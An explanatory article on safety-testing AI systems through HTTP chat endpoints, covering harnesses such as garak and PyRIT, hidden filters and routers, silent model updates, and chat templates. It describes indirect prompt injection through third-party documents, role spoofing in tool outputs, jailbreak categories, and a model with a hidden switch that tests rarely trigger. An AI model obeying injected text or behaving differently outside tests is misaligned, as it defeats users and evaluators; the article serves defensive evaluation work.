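# Safety testing of AI systems through an HTTP chat endpoint

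## What a test assumes when it treats an AI system as a chat endpoint

Safety testing checks whether an AI system will help with crimes, leak private data or take unauthorised actions. Much of this testing is automated. A program sends prepared texts, sometimes tens of thousands of them, to a web address and scores each text reply. The tester needs little from the system's maker beyond the address and an access key, but the method assumes a simpler system than many now in use.

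An AI system is built around a model, a trained network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) into further tokens. A model by itself cannot look up a document, remember a customer or move money. The system includes the model and everything deployed around it: instructions, filters, tools, search, memory and the routing that selects a model for each request. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction in recital 97, under which a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission treats AI agents as systems because they usually have some kind of interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that lawmakers need the distinction to place different duties on model providers and system providers. It also matters to testers, because a web address leads to a system, and any part of that system may be responsible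 for the reply.

A chat endpoint is a web address to which a program sends requests over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Each request has headers, which carry details such as the caller's key, and usually a body, which carries the content. The response also has a body, along with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 429 when the caller has sent too many requests. The bodies are often in JSON, a text format made up of named fields.

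The harness is the program that sends the test inputs, records the outputs and scores them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this an "evaluation harness" and uses "agent harness" for the software that lets a model call tools and act, so readers of test results should check which one a writer means. The judge decides whether a result counts as harmful, and may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

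### One request in garak

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source harness of the same name and compares it to Nmap, which explores a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. In garak, a probe supplies the attack prompts, a generator passes each prompt to the target, and a detector evaluates the response. The target can be almost anything that takes text and returns text. Examples in garak's documentation include a raw language model, a chatbot endpoint and a dialogue system with no language model.

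To test a system behind a web address, the tester uses garak's REST connector (REST is a common style of web interface for programs). The tester writes a request template with the marker `$INPUT` where the prompt should go. In the example in garak's documentation, the request body has a single field, `{"text": "$INPUT"}`. For each prompt, garak replaces the marker with the prompt, adds the API key to the headers and posts the request. It then takes the value of one JSON field in the reply, which the tester named in advance, and passes that string to the detectors as the output.

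The detectors receive nothing else from the reply, even if the JSON also holds a list of documents the system consulted, a warning from a content filter or a record that a payment went through. A tester who wants those fields has to extend the connector with new code.

By default, the connector waits 20 seconds for a reply. A plain chatbot will usually answer in that time, but a system that searches documents and calls tools first may not, so the prompts that trigger the most searches and tool calls are the most likely to leave no result. The documentation does not specify whether garak then repeats the request, skips it or ends the run. Testers can find out before a long test by trying the connector against a deliberately slow address.

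garak resends a request when it receives a 429 status code. This is sensible if the endpoint is just busy, but retries can have side effects. UC San Diego warns users of its own AI service that a retry can create a second response and a second charge. If the system can act, a retry could also create a second action. An operator might also return 429 on purpose to slow down a caller who looks like an attacker. The harness would then count a request that got through on a retry as a success and leave the defence out of the result.

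The tester can also give garak a list of skip codes, which is empty by default and takes precedence over the retry rule. When garak receives a listed code, it gives up on getting a reply and moves on. This can distort the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as producing the harmful result. If a filter outside the model blocks 40 of 100 attack prompts with an error code, and 6 of the other 60 draw a harmful reply, the rate is 6% when the blocks count as failed attacks and 10% when the tester leaves them out. Such a block differs from a refusal, in which the model itself declines the request in an ordinary reply.

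There are two smaller problems with the settings. The documentation gives `text` as the default reply field in one place and no default in another, so it is safer to name the field. It also lists a maximum length of 150 tokens, but the example template has no place for that number, so a request built from the template would not include the limit. The endpoint's own settings would then determine the length of the reply, regardless of the tester's configuration file.

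PyRIT, a harness from Microsoft, follows the same pattern. In *HTTP Target*, Microsoft's guide to the feature, the tester pastes in a raw HTTP request with `{PROMPT}` where the prompt should go and names one field to read back. The example again sets a 20-second timeout. One of the guide's sample runs shows how much a result can depend on the judge. The request capped replies at 50 tokens, and a second model judged whether the target had given help with cheque fraud. It scored the run a success after two turns, although by its own written rationale the reply did not yet contain explicit instructions. The cap had cut that reply off at the start of a new paragraph.

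### What lies outside the text

Suppose a bank runs a support assistant for its customers. The bank has written a system prompt, a set of instructions that the system places before the customer's text and that the customer does not see. The assistant can search a document store that holds the bank's help pages as well as letters and invoices from outside the bank. It has three tools, which let it read an account, make a payment or change a customer's contact details. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is structured output that requests an action from the surrounding software. Customers can upload images, such as a photograph of a bill, and the assistant keeps notes on past chats.

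A harness that sends text and reads one field back treats this assistant as a function from one text to another. In symbols:

`y ~ f(x)`

Here x is the user's text and y is the reply. The sign ~ means that y is a random draw, since the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. This is the chat-endpoint assumption. A fuller description of the bank's assistant needs more letters:

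`(y, a, s') ~ F(x, c, d, s)`

Among the inputs, c stands for the system prompt and settings, d for content from third parties (such as an invoice in the document store or the text on a photographed bill), and s for the state the system keeps between requests. Among the outputs, a stands for actions such as a payment, and s' for the state after the request.

A harness that records only x and y still gets a number, but the number is an average over conditions that nobody wrote down:

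`P(y | x) = Σ w(c, d, s) · P(y | x, c, d, s)`

The sum runs over every combination of c, d and s, and the weight w is the share of test requests made under that combination. The sum leaves out the actions a and the new state s' because the harness discards them. If c never changed during the run, the average covers only one system prompt.

The weights affect the rate of harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bank's assistant gives a harmful reply half the time when its search returns one particular invoice, and never otherwise. In the test, the search returns that invoice for 2% of requests, so the measured rate of harm is 1%. Among real customers who ask about bills, the search returns it for 20% of requests, so the rate is 10%. The system is the same in both cases, and the harness reads the replies correctly.

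### Six assumptions

To read a result of this kind as a verdict on "the model", a tester has to accept six things.

1. One fixed model produces the reply. An outsider cannot see whether this is so. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, note that a provider may quietly serve a variant with less precise numbers in its weights, to save money, or a variant with further training, and that either can make the model less safe. Providers also update models in live use, sometimes from one day to the next, as Derczynski and colleagues observe. At the bank, a stock answer to questions about lost cards might involve no model.

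2. The tester knows or controls the instructions and history around the prompt. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, cite two studies in which small changes to a system prompt, or to its length, made a model's behaviour less safe. The way in can matter too, since a consumer app and a developer's interface may wrap the same question in different instructions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) finds that current benchmarks take it for granted that results from a developer's interface hold for the public chatbot.

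3. The reply text is the whole effect. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by announcing that it has booked a flight, when the thing to check is whether a reservation exists in the database. The same guide sketches a test for a refund agent. One part scores the tone and clarity of the conversation, another checks that the refund went through, and a third checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100. A harness that reads a single field can run only the part about tone and clarity. After a pilot with working applications, the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) recommended looking at the steps between input and output, and called this a necessity for agents.

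4. The user's text is the only way in. The bank's assistant also reads invoices and photographs, and a stranger may have written either. An attack whose instructions sit in such content is an indirect prompt injection. The customer who sets it off may have typed nothing worse than a question about a bill. Some harnesses allow for this: Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, define a target broadly enough to include an email or a web page that a model will later read.

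5. Requests are independent. Several common calculations depend on it. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic multiplies in the same way to show that an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. Independence did hold when Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a public game in which players coax a password out of a chatbot: the harness kept a record of the conversation and refined its prompts, while Gandalf forgot each message. The bank's assistant takes notes. A test prompt can therefore affect the reply to the next one, and if the harness follows garak's advice to run 32 attempts at a time against a remote endpoint, the order of influence will be hard to reconstruct.

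6. Behaviour on sampled inputs is enough to judge the model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) identifies an unstated premise here, that the risk in use will be no higher than the risk in the test. It then describes a model with an internal switch that inputs in the test almost never turn on and inputs in real use turn on far more often. A small calculation gives the scale of the problem. If one test prompt in 10,000 would flip such a switch, a run of 1,600 independent prompts has about an 85% chance of missing it altogether.

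A test can be useful even if none of these assumptions holds perfectly. A chatbot with no tools, memory or outside documents comes close to y ~ f(x), provided its operator doesn't change the model or the instructions during the run. The bank's assistant violates the third, fourth and fifth assumptions by design, and an outsider cannot confirm the first two from the replies alone.

### Why testers use the method

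Testing through a chat endpoint leaves much out, but it has practical advantages for finished products. Goh and colleagues, who had to test such products and mostly work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, advise development teams to put the entire application behind one API (an interface for other programs) and test it as a black box. Testers then don't need to know how the application works inside, can repeat the same test after every change, and interact with the application much as a user would. Goh and colleagues name garak, Inspect (from the UK's AI Security Institute) and Moonshot (from the AI Verify Foundation) as tools built on this approach.

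They object partly to tests of bare models. SafetyBench, for instance, uses multiple-choice questions, which is not how people talk to a chatbot. HarmBench describes the filters around a model as important but does not include them in the benchmark. An endpoint test covers the system prompt, the document search and the filters, even if the tester doesn't know they exist. Including these components makes a result hard to explain but brings it closer to what users get.

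Low cost is another attraction of automated testing through a chat endpoint. In the agency's pilot, the team wrote 1,600 basic prompts, applied attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones, and ran tests on two public-facing chatbots. A single model could judge the replies of both chatbots, even though their styles differed noticeably. According to Goh and colleagues, the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release. However, because the 33,600 prompts are variations on the original 1,600, they provide much less evidence for the sixth assumption than 33,600 independent draws would. Automated testing can also be slow. By garak's own account, a run that sends one request at a time often takes days and sometimes weeks.

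The method is also easy to apply to new systems, since moving garak from one chatbot to another can be as simple as changing an address, a template and the name of a field. Microsoft's guide shows how to test Bing Image Creator, which has no programming interface, by copying the request that a browser sends to it. This is often the only access that a customer, a journalist or a regulator has. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) makes black-box evaluation the first level of its framework because it requires no view of the model's design, its weights or how it was built. Many attackers have no more access than this either. Goh and colleagues claim only "a rough empirical assessment" of simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user. They add that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a system with a poor score can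 sometimes still be released, because a login requirement or some other outside measure can make attacks less likely.

Endpoint tests are most informative when the tester can run the same prompts against a bare model and against the system built on it. TrustyAI's *Out-Of-Tree Llama Stack provider for Garak Red-teaming*, an add-on for garak, includes this comparison as a standard feature. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* describes garak scans of four versions of a sample chatbot. The first was the bare model, and each later version added one protection: general instructions in the prompt, then "dialogue rails", which refuse unwanted topics, then "moderation rails", which check inputs and outputs. On requests for malicious code, the share of attacks that failed rose from 50.2% for the bare model to 92.2% with instructions and 100% with all the protections. The report in NVIDIA's *garak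 run* dates the scan to December 2023, and the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is long out of date.

A later draft of NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* repeats the exercise with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its figures are again the percentage of attacks that failed:

| Attack category in garak | Bare model | With instructions | Dialogue rails added | Moderation rails added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
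| Prompt injection (promptinject) | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Instructions concealed in other text (latentinjection) | 99 | 29 | 99 | 100 |
| Requests for malicious code (malwaregen) | 100 | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Well-known "do anything now" prompts (dan) | 16 | 27 | 25 | 100 |
| Automated search for a working attack (tap) | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Instructions alone lowered protection in 12 of the 16 categories, but raised it in 8 of 12 in the older scan. A test of the bare Llama model would have missed this. NVIDIA gives no reason for the drop, and the accompanying text still recommends instructions as a way to reduce successful attacks. Some of the drop may come from how garak's detectors classified the replies. With every protection in place, the score reached 100% in 14 categories, but NVIDIA did not check whether the rails also blocked legitimate requests, and a chatbot that refused every request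 would have scored just as well.

NVIDIA could attribute each change to a component because it had assembled all four versions itself. An outside tester of the bank's assistant would have one address and one set of figures, with no label showing which version had produced them.

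## Finding out what produces the reply

A request to the bank's assistant may pass through several components before it reaches a model, and the reply may pass through more on its way back. An operator can change any of these components without changing the model. The auditor may then have examined one configuration while users get another, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "configuration drift". Its examples include a relaxed filter threshold, a new safety classifier, and routing rules that change for some users or at certain times of day.

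### Components between the request and the model

An input filter checks the user's text and can stop it before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the model's reply. If an input filter stops 60 of 100 attack prompts and the model refuses the other 40, the system gets a perfect score, but the same model might do much worse in a product without the filter. Some filters return an error code, while others return an ordinary reply with a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that", which a test harness will count as a refusal by the model. A stock reply is identical for unrelated prompts, whereas a model's refusals usually vary. Timing can also indicate a filter, since an input filter can respond faster than a model could write a sentence, and an output filter may cut off a reply that has already begun to appear.

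A hidden system prompt can move a score in either direction, as NVIDIA's scans showed. A tester may notice that the replies use a product name, or steer away from subjects that the bare model discusses freely. Some APIs also report how many tokens the model received. A count well above the length of the tester's own text suggests that the operator added something, though a normal count proves little, because a provider can leave its own text out of the figure. Asking the model what it is doesn't settle much either, since the answer depends on its training and on the system prompt. (Whether the system obeys a system prompt that the tester supplies is a separate matter.)

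Web search puts text from outside pages into the model's input, so the reply depends partly on what the search returned that day. Citations, longer delays and knowledge of very recent events are signs that the system searched. A lack of citations is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a system can search without citing anything.

Operators often use a router to save money or to send hard questions to a stronger model, but a router can also respond to risk. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) cite an OpenAI announcement that ChatGPT might move users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They found no sign that this router was active for API requests. If it was not, an API test about self-harm would measure the model that the app was moving such conversations away from.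 To detect a router, a tester can look for response times or reply lengths that fall into two clusters, especially if the sensitive prompts are mostly in one of them. Some APIs also name the model in a field of the reply.

A fallback model answers when a filter fires or when the main model is unavailable. Suppose a filter diverts 30 of every 100 attack prompts to a fallback model, which gives a harmful reply to 20% of them, while the main model gives one to 2% of the other 70. The combined rate is:

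`0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%`

Every reply arrives with status code 200, so the harness records no blocks or errors, and the tester reports 7.4% for a main model whose own rate was 2%. A very cautious fallback model would instead lower the reported rate. In both cases the score describes the two models and the filter that divides the prompts between them. An abrupt change in style or ability from one prompt to the next may be a sign that a fallback model replied. Some fallbacks are unrelated to safety. According to Brundage and colleagues, overloaded providers sometimes substitute a weaker model, or a quantized one (a copy whose weights are stored less precisely), without telling anyone.

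A tester also can't tell from a model's name which safeguards are in place. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer usually runs many versions at once, some built for a single customer with different guardrails. Auditors may also get a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, to find out what could happen if those safeguards failed. A score for one version is poor evidence about another, even if both have the same weights.

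Silent updates are the hardest changes to notice because no single reply shows them, and they can be short-lived. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the update a week later, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. A three-week test spanning that week would have mixed replies from two quite different versions under one name.

### One model through an app and an API

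A tester can estimate how much the components around a model matter by putting the same questions to the model through two interfaces. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Ro Encarnación and three colleagues did this with GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users. They took 401 questions from two benchmarks, 203 from SafetyBench and 198 from BBQ, which tells a short story and asks a question that invites a stereotype. They put each question to the ChatGPT app and to OpenAI's API, three times with web search on and three times with it off, and collected 4,812 replies in total. They used a fresh, logged-out browser session for each question to the app, and collected everything within one week to limit the effect of updates.

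In the table, "accuracy" is the percentage of replies that matched the benchmark's answer. The last three columns show how often two replies to the same question chose different options, as a percentage of pairs.

| Benchmark | Search | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, app | Two API replies differ | Two app replies differ | API and app replies differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | off | 81.9 | 79.1 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
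| BBQ | on | 77.8 | 75.9 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| SafetyBench | off | 88.5 | 85.9 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| SafetyBench | on | 80.6 | 84.4 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 11.3 |

Without search, the app was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Search lowered accuracy in every case, but on SafetyBench it reduced the API's score by 7.9 points and the app's by only 1.5, which made the app more accurate, at 84.4% to the API's 80.6%. The usual API test, run without search, would have overstated the app's SafetyBench accuracy with search by about four points.

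The gaps between interfaces are small, and on BBQ they could be due to chance. They are statistically significant at the 5% level on SafetyBench, but random scoring of unclear replies weakens that result a little. Encarnación and colleagues could not make out the answer in 32 SafetyBench replies, so they followed the benchmark's rules and picked an option at random for each. The 2.6-point gap without search amounts to about 16 of the 609 replies in each condition, so if most of those 32 fell in one condition, they could account for much of the gap.

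Search has a larger effect, but this is the effect of making search available, whether or not a reply uses it. With search on, only 32% of API replies to BBQ questions cited a source, compared with 47% of app replies. On SafetyBench, the figures were 74% for the API and 61% for the app. On average, only 4% of all the web pages cited for a given question appeared in both the API's and the app's replies.

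Replies from different interfaces disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as two replies from the less consistent interface. The interface therefore adds some disagreement beyond the model's randomness, but most of the disagreement would have been there anyway. On BBQ without search, two app replies differed 10% of the time, and an app reply differed from an API reply 13% of the time. Someone who compares a single run of each could easily mistake randomness for an effect of the interface.

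The API and the app differed more in the text of their replies than in which option they chose. Without search, 39% of the API's SafetyBench replies contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the app's. A multiple-choice score doesn't measure this difference, but a judge checking the replies for harmful content would have much more text to examine in the longer ones.

The audit has clear limits for safety testing. It covers one product in one week, all the questions are multiple-choice, and none of them is an attack. The system refused only six times in 4,812 replies, always on BBQ with search off, and it never refused the same question in all three runs through a given interface. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is functionally useless if a user can get past it by resubmitting the question. The general point is sound, but these six refusals are weak evidence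 of how the system handles dangerous requests, because the questions were about stereotypes and each offered "can't be determined" as a harmless answer.

Kirgis and colleagues found much larger gaps in longer, open-ended conversations. They tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages, and a second model, Kimi K2, played a troubled user for 20 turns. For the app, research assistants pasted the messages back and forth by hand. Two of them graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. Each instance counted for one to three points, depending on its strength.

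For GPT-4o, harmful behaviour averaged 12.7 points per turn through the API and 7.4 in the app, and the app suggested outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5, harmful behaviour was slightly lower through the API (1.95 points) than in the app (2.26), but with 14 conversations in each condition, that gap is well within the margin of error. The choice of interface therefore changes how much safer the newer model appears. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 when measured through the API, but only 3.3 in the app.

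These API tests used endpoints that OpenAI offers for studying the models in ChatGPT, so a careless choice of model does not explain the gap. Kirgis and colleagues suggest possible causes including system prompts, tools, filters, quantization and further training, but could not tell which was responsible. They also reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, which put another company between the harness and the model.

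In the same study, Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results for the same 14 openings from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. In August GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, but by October it showed much more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in the harness is unlikely to explain the reversal. The endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, had not changed. According to OpenAI's documentation, it points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses.

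A dated result is still evidence about the version that was tested, but it stops being evidence about the product once the tester can no longer tell whether that version is in use. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, with changes like this, the attention paid to safety benchmarks is "practically for naught".

Neither study measured the effects of a user's own history, because Encarnación and colleagues stayed logged out and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 people to paste 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and copy back the replies. When a prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of API replies from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in 35% of replies from the users' accounts.

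That comparison mixes personalisation with everything else that differs between an app and an API. To isolate personalisation, Wang and colleagues placed simulated chat histories before 514 general-knowledge questions and sent them through the API. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with a history that it never gave in ten runs without one. None of this tested safety directly, but it suggests that testing in a fresh API session can miss answers that real users get.

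### Checking whether an API serves the model it names

Many companies sell access to the same openly published models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a standard statistical test to detect whether a provider has altered the model it serves. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference copy and to the API, then checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same source.

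Because a model's replies vary, two samples will differ even if nothing is wrong. The test has to show that replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source. To do this, Gao and colleagues score a pair of replies by counting the positions at which both have the same character. They then compute a distance between the samples:

`distance = (mean match within reference) + (mean match within API) − 2 × (mean match between them)`

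Only replies to the same prompt are paired. Suppose, hypothetically, that two reference replies match at 30 positions on average, two API replies at 34, and a reference reply and an API reply at 28. The distance is 30 + 34 − 2 × 28 = 8. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To test whether a distance of 8 could be due to chance, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random into two new samples and recompute the distance, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the sources are the same. An API that serves the reference model unaltered will fail this test about one time in 20.

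With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically detected an alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision. It could also detect further training on just 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were fragments of Wikipedia. This is useful for safety testing because prompts unrelated to the subject of the retraining can still reveal it. The test caught every substitution of one model for another except between closely related Llama models, where it caught about three in four.

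Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven behaved differently from the weights Meta had published. Most of these belonged to Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity, and Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and adds that no provider learned of the results before publication.

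A failed test shows a difference, which may or may not be harmful. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy, and none of the prompts measured safety. The test also can't identify the cause of the difference, which could as easily be a hidden system prompt as altered weights.

A pass is also limited evidence. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, so either the endpoints in the audit were not quantized or the test did not detect it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access under the names of well-known models. It cautions that a pass does not guarantee that a service runs the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. The paper combines the test with fingerprinting, which identifies a model by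 comparing its replies to set questions with those of known models. The two methods broadly agreed. At one provider, for example, the supposed GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions.

Closed models such as GPT-5 have no published weights to compare with. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses replies from the official API as the reference, which can expose a dishonest reseller but can't check the developer's own service. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier replies from the same endpoint as the reference, which any tester can do. The tester can then check whether the endpoint has changed without knowing what was originally behind it.

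A router or filter that reacts only to dangerous requests won't affect replies about Wikipedia articles, so a safety tester should draw some of the prompts from the kind of material the main test uses. *Real Money, Fake Models* includes two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, among its four benchmarks.

### Obstacles during a test

Brundage and colleagues list the practical problems that outside evaluators meet even with working access to an API:

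- Providers break assumptions that used to be safe, for instance by adding a new reasoning setting, and give no warning.
- Some API bugs appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours.
- Very large, slow models have bugs of their own, such as servers that time out.
- Overloaded providers switch to quantized or weaker models without notification.
- Rate limits can be "crushingly low".
- Model updates during an evaluation invalidate the results collected so far.
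- Third parties have few ways to verify that a model has changed.
- Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days.

The list has no figures for how often each problem occurs, and where published sources were lacking, Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience of such work. Several of the problems make each other worse. For example, the 33,600 prompts of the Singapore pilot would take 56 hours at ten requests a minute but more than three weeks at one a minute, which leaves far more time for an update to occur during the test.

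### A procedure for testers

Before the test, the tester should put these questions to the provider in writing:

- Which version of which model answers at this address, and can a router, a fallback or heavy load send a request to another one?
- Which filters check the input and output, and what does the caller receive when one of them fires?
- Does the provider add instructions or search results to the request?
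- In what ways do the model, instructions and safeguards at this address differ from those in the product that customers use?
- Does the provider plan any changes during the test, and will it announce unplanned ones?
- Will it train on the test prompts? (Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to rule this out.)

The test report should label the answers as the provider's claims. Brundage and colleagues propose an audit scheme in which an auditor at the lowest level of assurance relies heavily on what the company says. Verification that the system under examination is the one in use begins at the next level, and it requires more access than an endpoint gives.

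Next, the tester should fix whatever the interface allows, including the model version, the temperature (which controls how random the replies are), the maximum length, the reasoning and search settings, and the type of account. A version name with a date is better than one that ends in "latest". Kirgis and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5 as their automated judge, so the judge had a fixed name, although the systems under test did not. If requests go through an intermediary, the tester may also be able to fix which provider receives them. A dated name fixes only the model, so the operator can still change a filter or a router. It may also refer to a version that the public no longer gets. If the app uses the latest version, a tester can run the main test on the dated version and send a smaller sample to the latest as a check.

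For every request, the harness should save the exact text sent, the time, the account, the status code, the headers and the full response body. It should log each retry separately. The model name, the token counts, the reason the reply ended, any list of sources and the response time are the most likely to reveal a hidden component. Saving all of this with garak requires extending the connector. With an app, the tester can save the page and any panel of sources, and note whether the account was logged in.

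Finally, the tester needs a fixed set of control prompts to resend throughout the test. About 25 ordinary, open-ended prompts with ten replies each are enough for the method of Gao and colleagues. Another 20 should be borderline requests that the system refuses about half the time, because a small change in its caution affects these most. A few harmless questions that contain alarming words can show whether a filter has become stricter. The tester should leave the control prompts out of the main score.

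The first round of replies, collected just before the test, is the reference. Later rounds should follow at regular intervals and at different times of day, with a last one after the final test prompt. The 20 borderline prompts yield 200 replies per round. If the system refuses about half of them, chance alone will rarely move the refusal rate by more than 10 percentage points between two rounds. At the usual 5% threshold, a tester who makes 20 comparisons with an unchanged system should expect one false alarm, so a 1% threshold and an immediate repeat of any failed round are sensible. Ten rounds of the 25 ordinary prompts take 2,500 requests, about 7% of the number in the Singapore pilot. Where rate limits are very low, fewer rounds of the same size are better than many small ones, which would miss all but the largest changes.

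If a repeated round also fails, the tester should stop the run, ask the provider what changed, and look through the log for the point where replies began to differ. Results from before and after that point should go in separate columns. Resending a few hundred of the earlier attack prompts will show whether the change affected the safety score or only the style of the replies.

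## Controlling the system prompt and the conversation history

A model's reply depends on the system prompt and the earlier turns of the conversation as well as the user's latest message. Some interfaces let the tester write all of this text. Others accept only the latest message, which prevents the tester from trying some attacks and changes what the results mean.

### How messages become one sequence

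A developer's API usually takes a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The system message contains the deployer's instructions, user messages come from the person chatting, assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, just as a model without chat training does. Software therefore has to convert the list into a single sequence, using rules called the model's chat template.

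Suppose a customer has asked the bank's assistant about a late fee, received an answer, and now asks for a refund. The template writes a marker that opens a message, then the word "system", the bank's instructions and a marker that closes the message. It does the same for the customer's question, the assistant's answer and the request for a refund, each with its own role. Finally it opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. In symbols:

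`y ~ f(T[(system, c), (user, x₁), (assistant, y₁), (user, x₂)])`

T is the template, c is the system prompt, x₁ and x₂ are the customer's two messages, y₁ is the first answer, and y is the reply under test.

The same words carry different authority in different roles. "Waive the late fee" is the bank's policy if it is in the system prompt, a request if the customer types it, and only text if it is in an invoice a tool fetched. Developers train models to respect this ranking. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its gpt-oss models, ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant, and tool, and the higher role prevails when instructions conflict. A tester who puts instructions in the system role when the product puts them in the developer role therefore gives them more authority than they have in the product.

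Nothing in the sequence enforces the ranking, so a model can get it wrong. The markers between messages are special tokens, which the software reserves for the template. If a customer types the same characters, they become ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could always identify the sender by finding the last special token and reading the role after it. They found that models also rely on style and layout, so a short instruction looks like a user's message and structured data looks like a tool's output. In one set of tests on six commercial models, they compared malicious instructions from the user with the same instructions placed in a tool's output and made to resemble a user's message. Depending on the model, the instructions in the tool's output succeeded 63% to 104% as often as the user's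 own. The researchers did not filter the tool's output, so a product that does may resist these instructions better.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, measured more directly how much a message's role affects a model's response. They gave models a chain of reasoning that contained a false claim, repeated the claim word for word in another role, and asked for a check. On 30 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected the claim once when it came as a tool result, 18 times as a user message and 26 times as a memory note in the system message. The supposed tool was a calculator, which may have made its output more credible, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The paper's headline gains of 23 to 93 percentage points may come partly from showing the claim twice, because the baseline shows it only once, in the model's own reasoning.

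Templates differ between models. Gemma 3 has no tool role, for example, so Chen and colleagues could not run the tool condition on it. Testers who run open models on their own computers have to get the template right because, according to Hugging Face, the wrong markers make a chat model perform drastically worse. In the open-source lm-evaluation-harness, the template and the system prompt are separate options (*chat templates*), and a tester should check both. Some templates also add text. The sample in OpenAI's harmony documentation opens with a system message that includes the current date. If the software fills in the date automatically, the same test sends slightly different tokens on different days.

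### The tester's prompt and the product's prompt

Through a developer's API, a tester can usually supply the system prompt. The results then apply to the model behind that API under that prompt. Testers can use this setup to compare models under the same instructions and to measure how much the instructions matter. It also shows what another company could make the model do, because any customer of the API can write a system prompt. It can't replace a test of a product, because the tester's prompt is only a rough copy of the product's. For example, the prompt "You are a helpful assistant for a bank's customers" leaves out the rules that the bank gives its own assistant.

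A tester using the bank's own app can't see or change the system prompt. Customers get the same prompt, so the result applies to the product as it was on the day of the test, but the tester can't tell how much of a good score comes from the prompt. If most of it does, an employee who later shortens the prompt could undo the protection. The bank could give the tester its prompt to use with the developer's API. That would show what the prompt contributes, although the test would still leave out the bank's filters, search and routing.

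Many comparisons of models use one neutral system prompt. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models under a two-sentence prompt that described a helpful research assistant and asked for complete answers. They considered omitting the prompt, but in pilot runs without it, the models differed more on harmless questions. Using a neutral prompt tests all models under the same conditions, but it can underrate the safety of a model that refuses dangerous requests only when its system prompt tells it to, if every real product includes that instruction.

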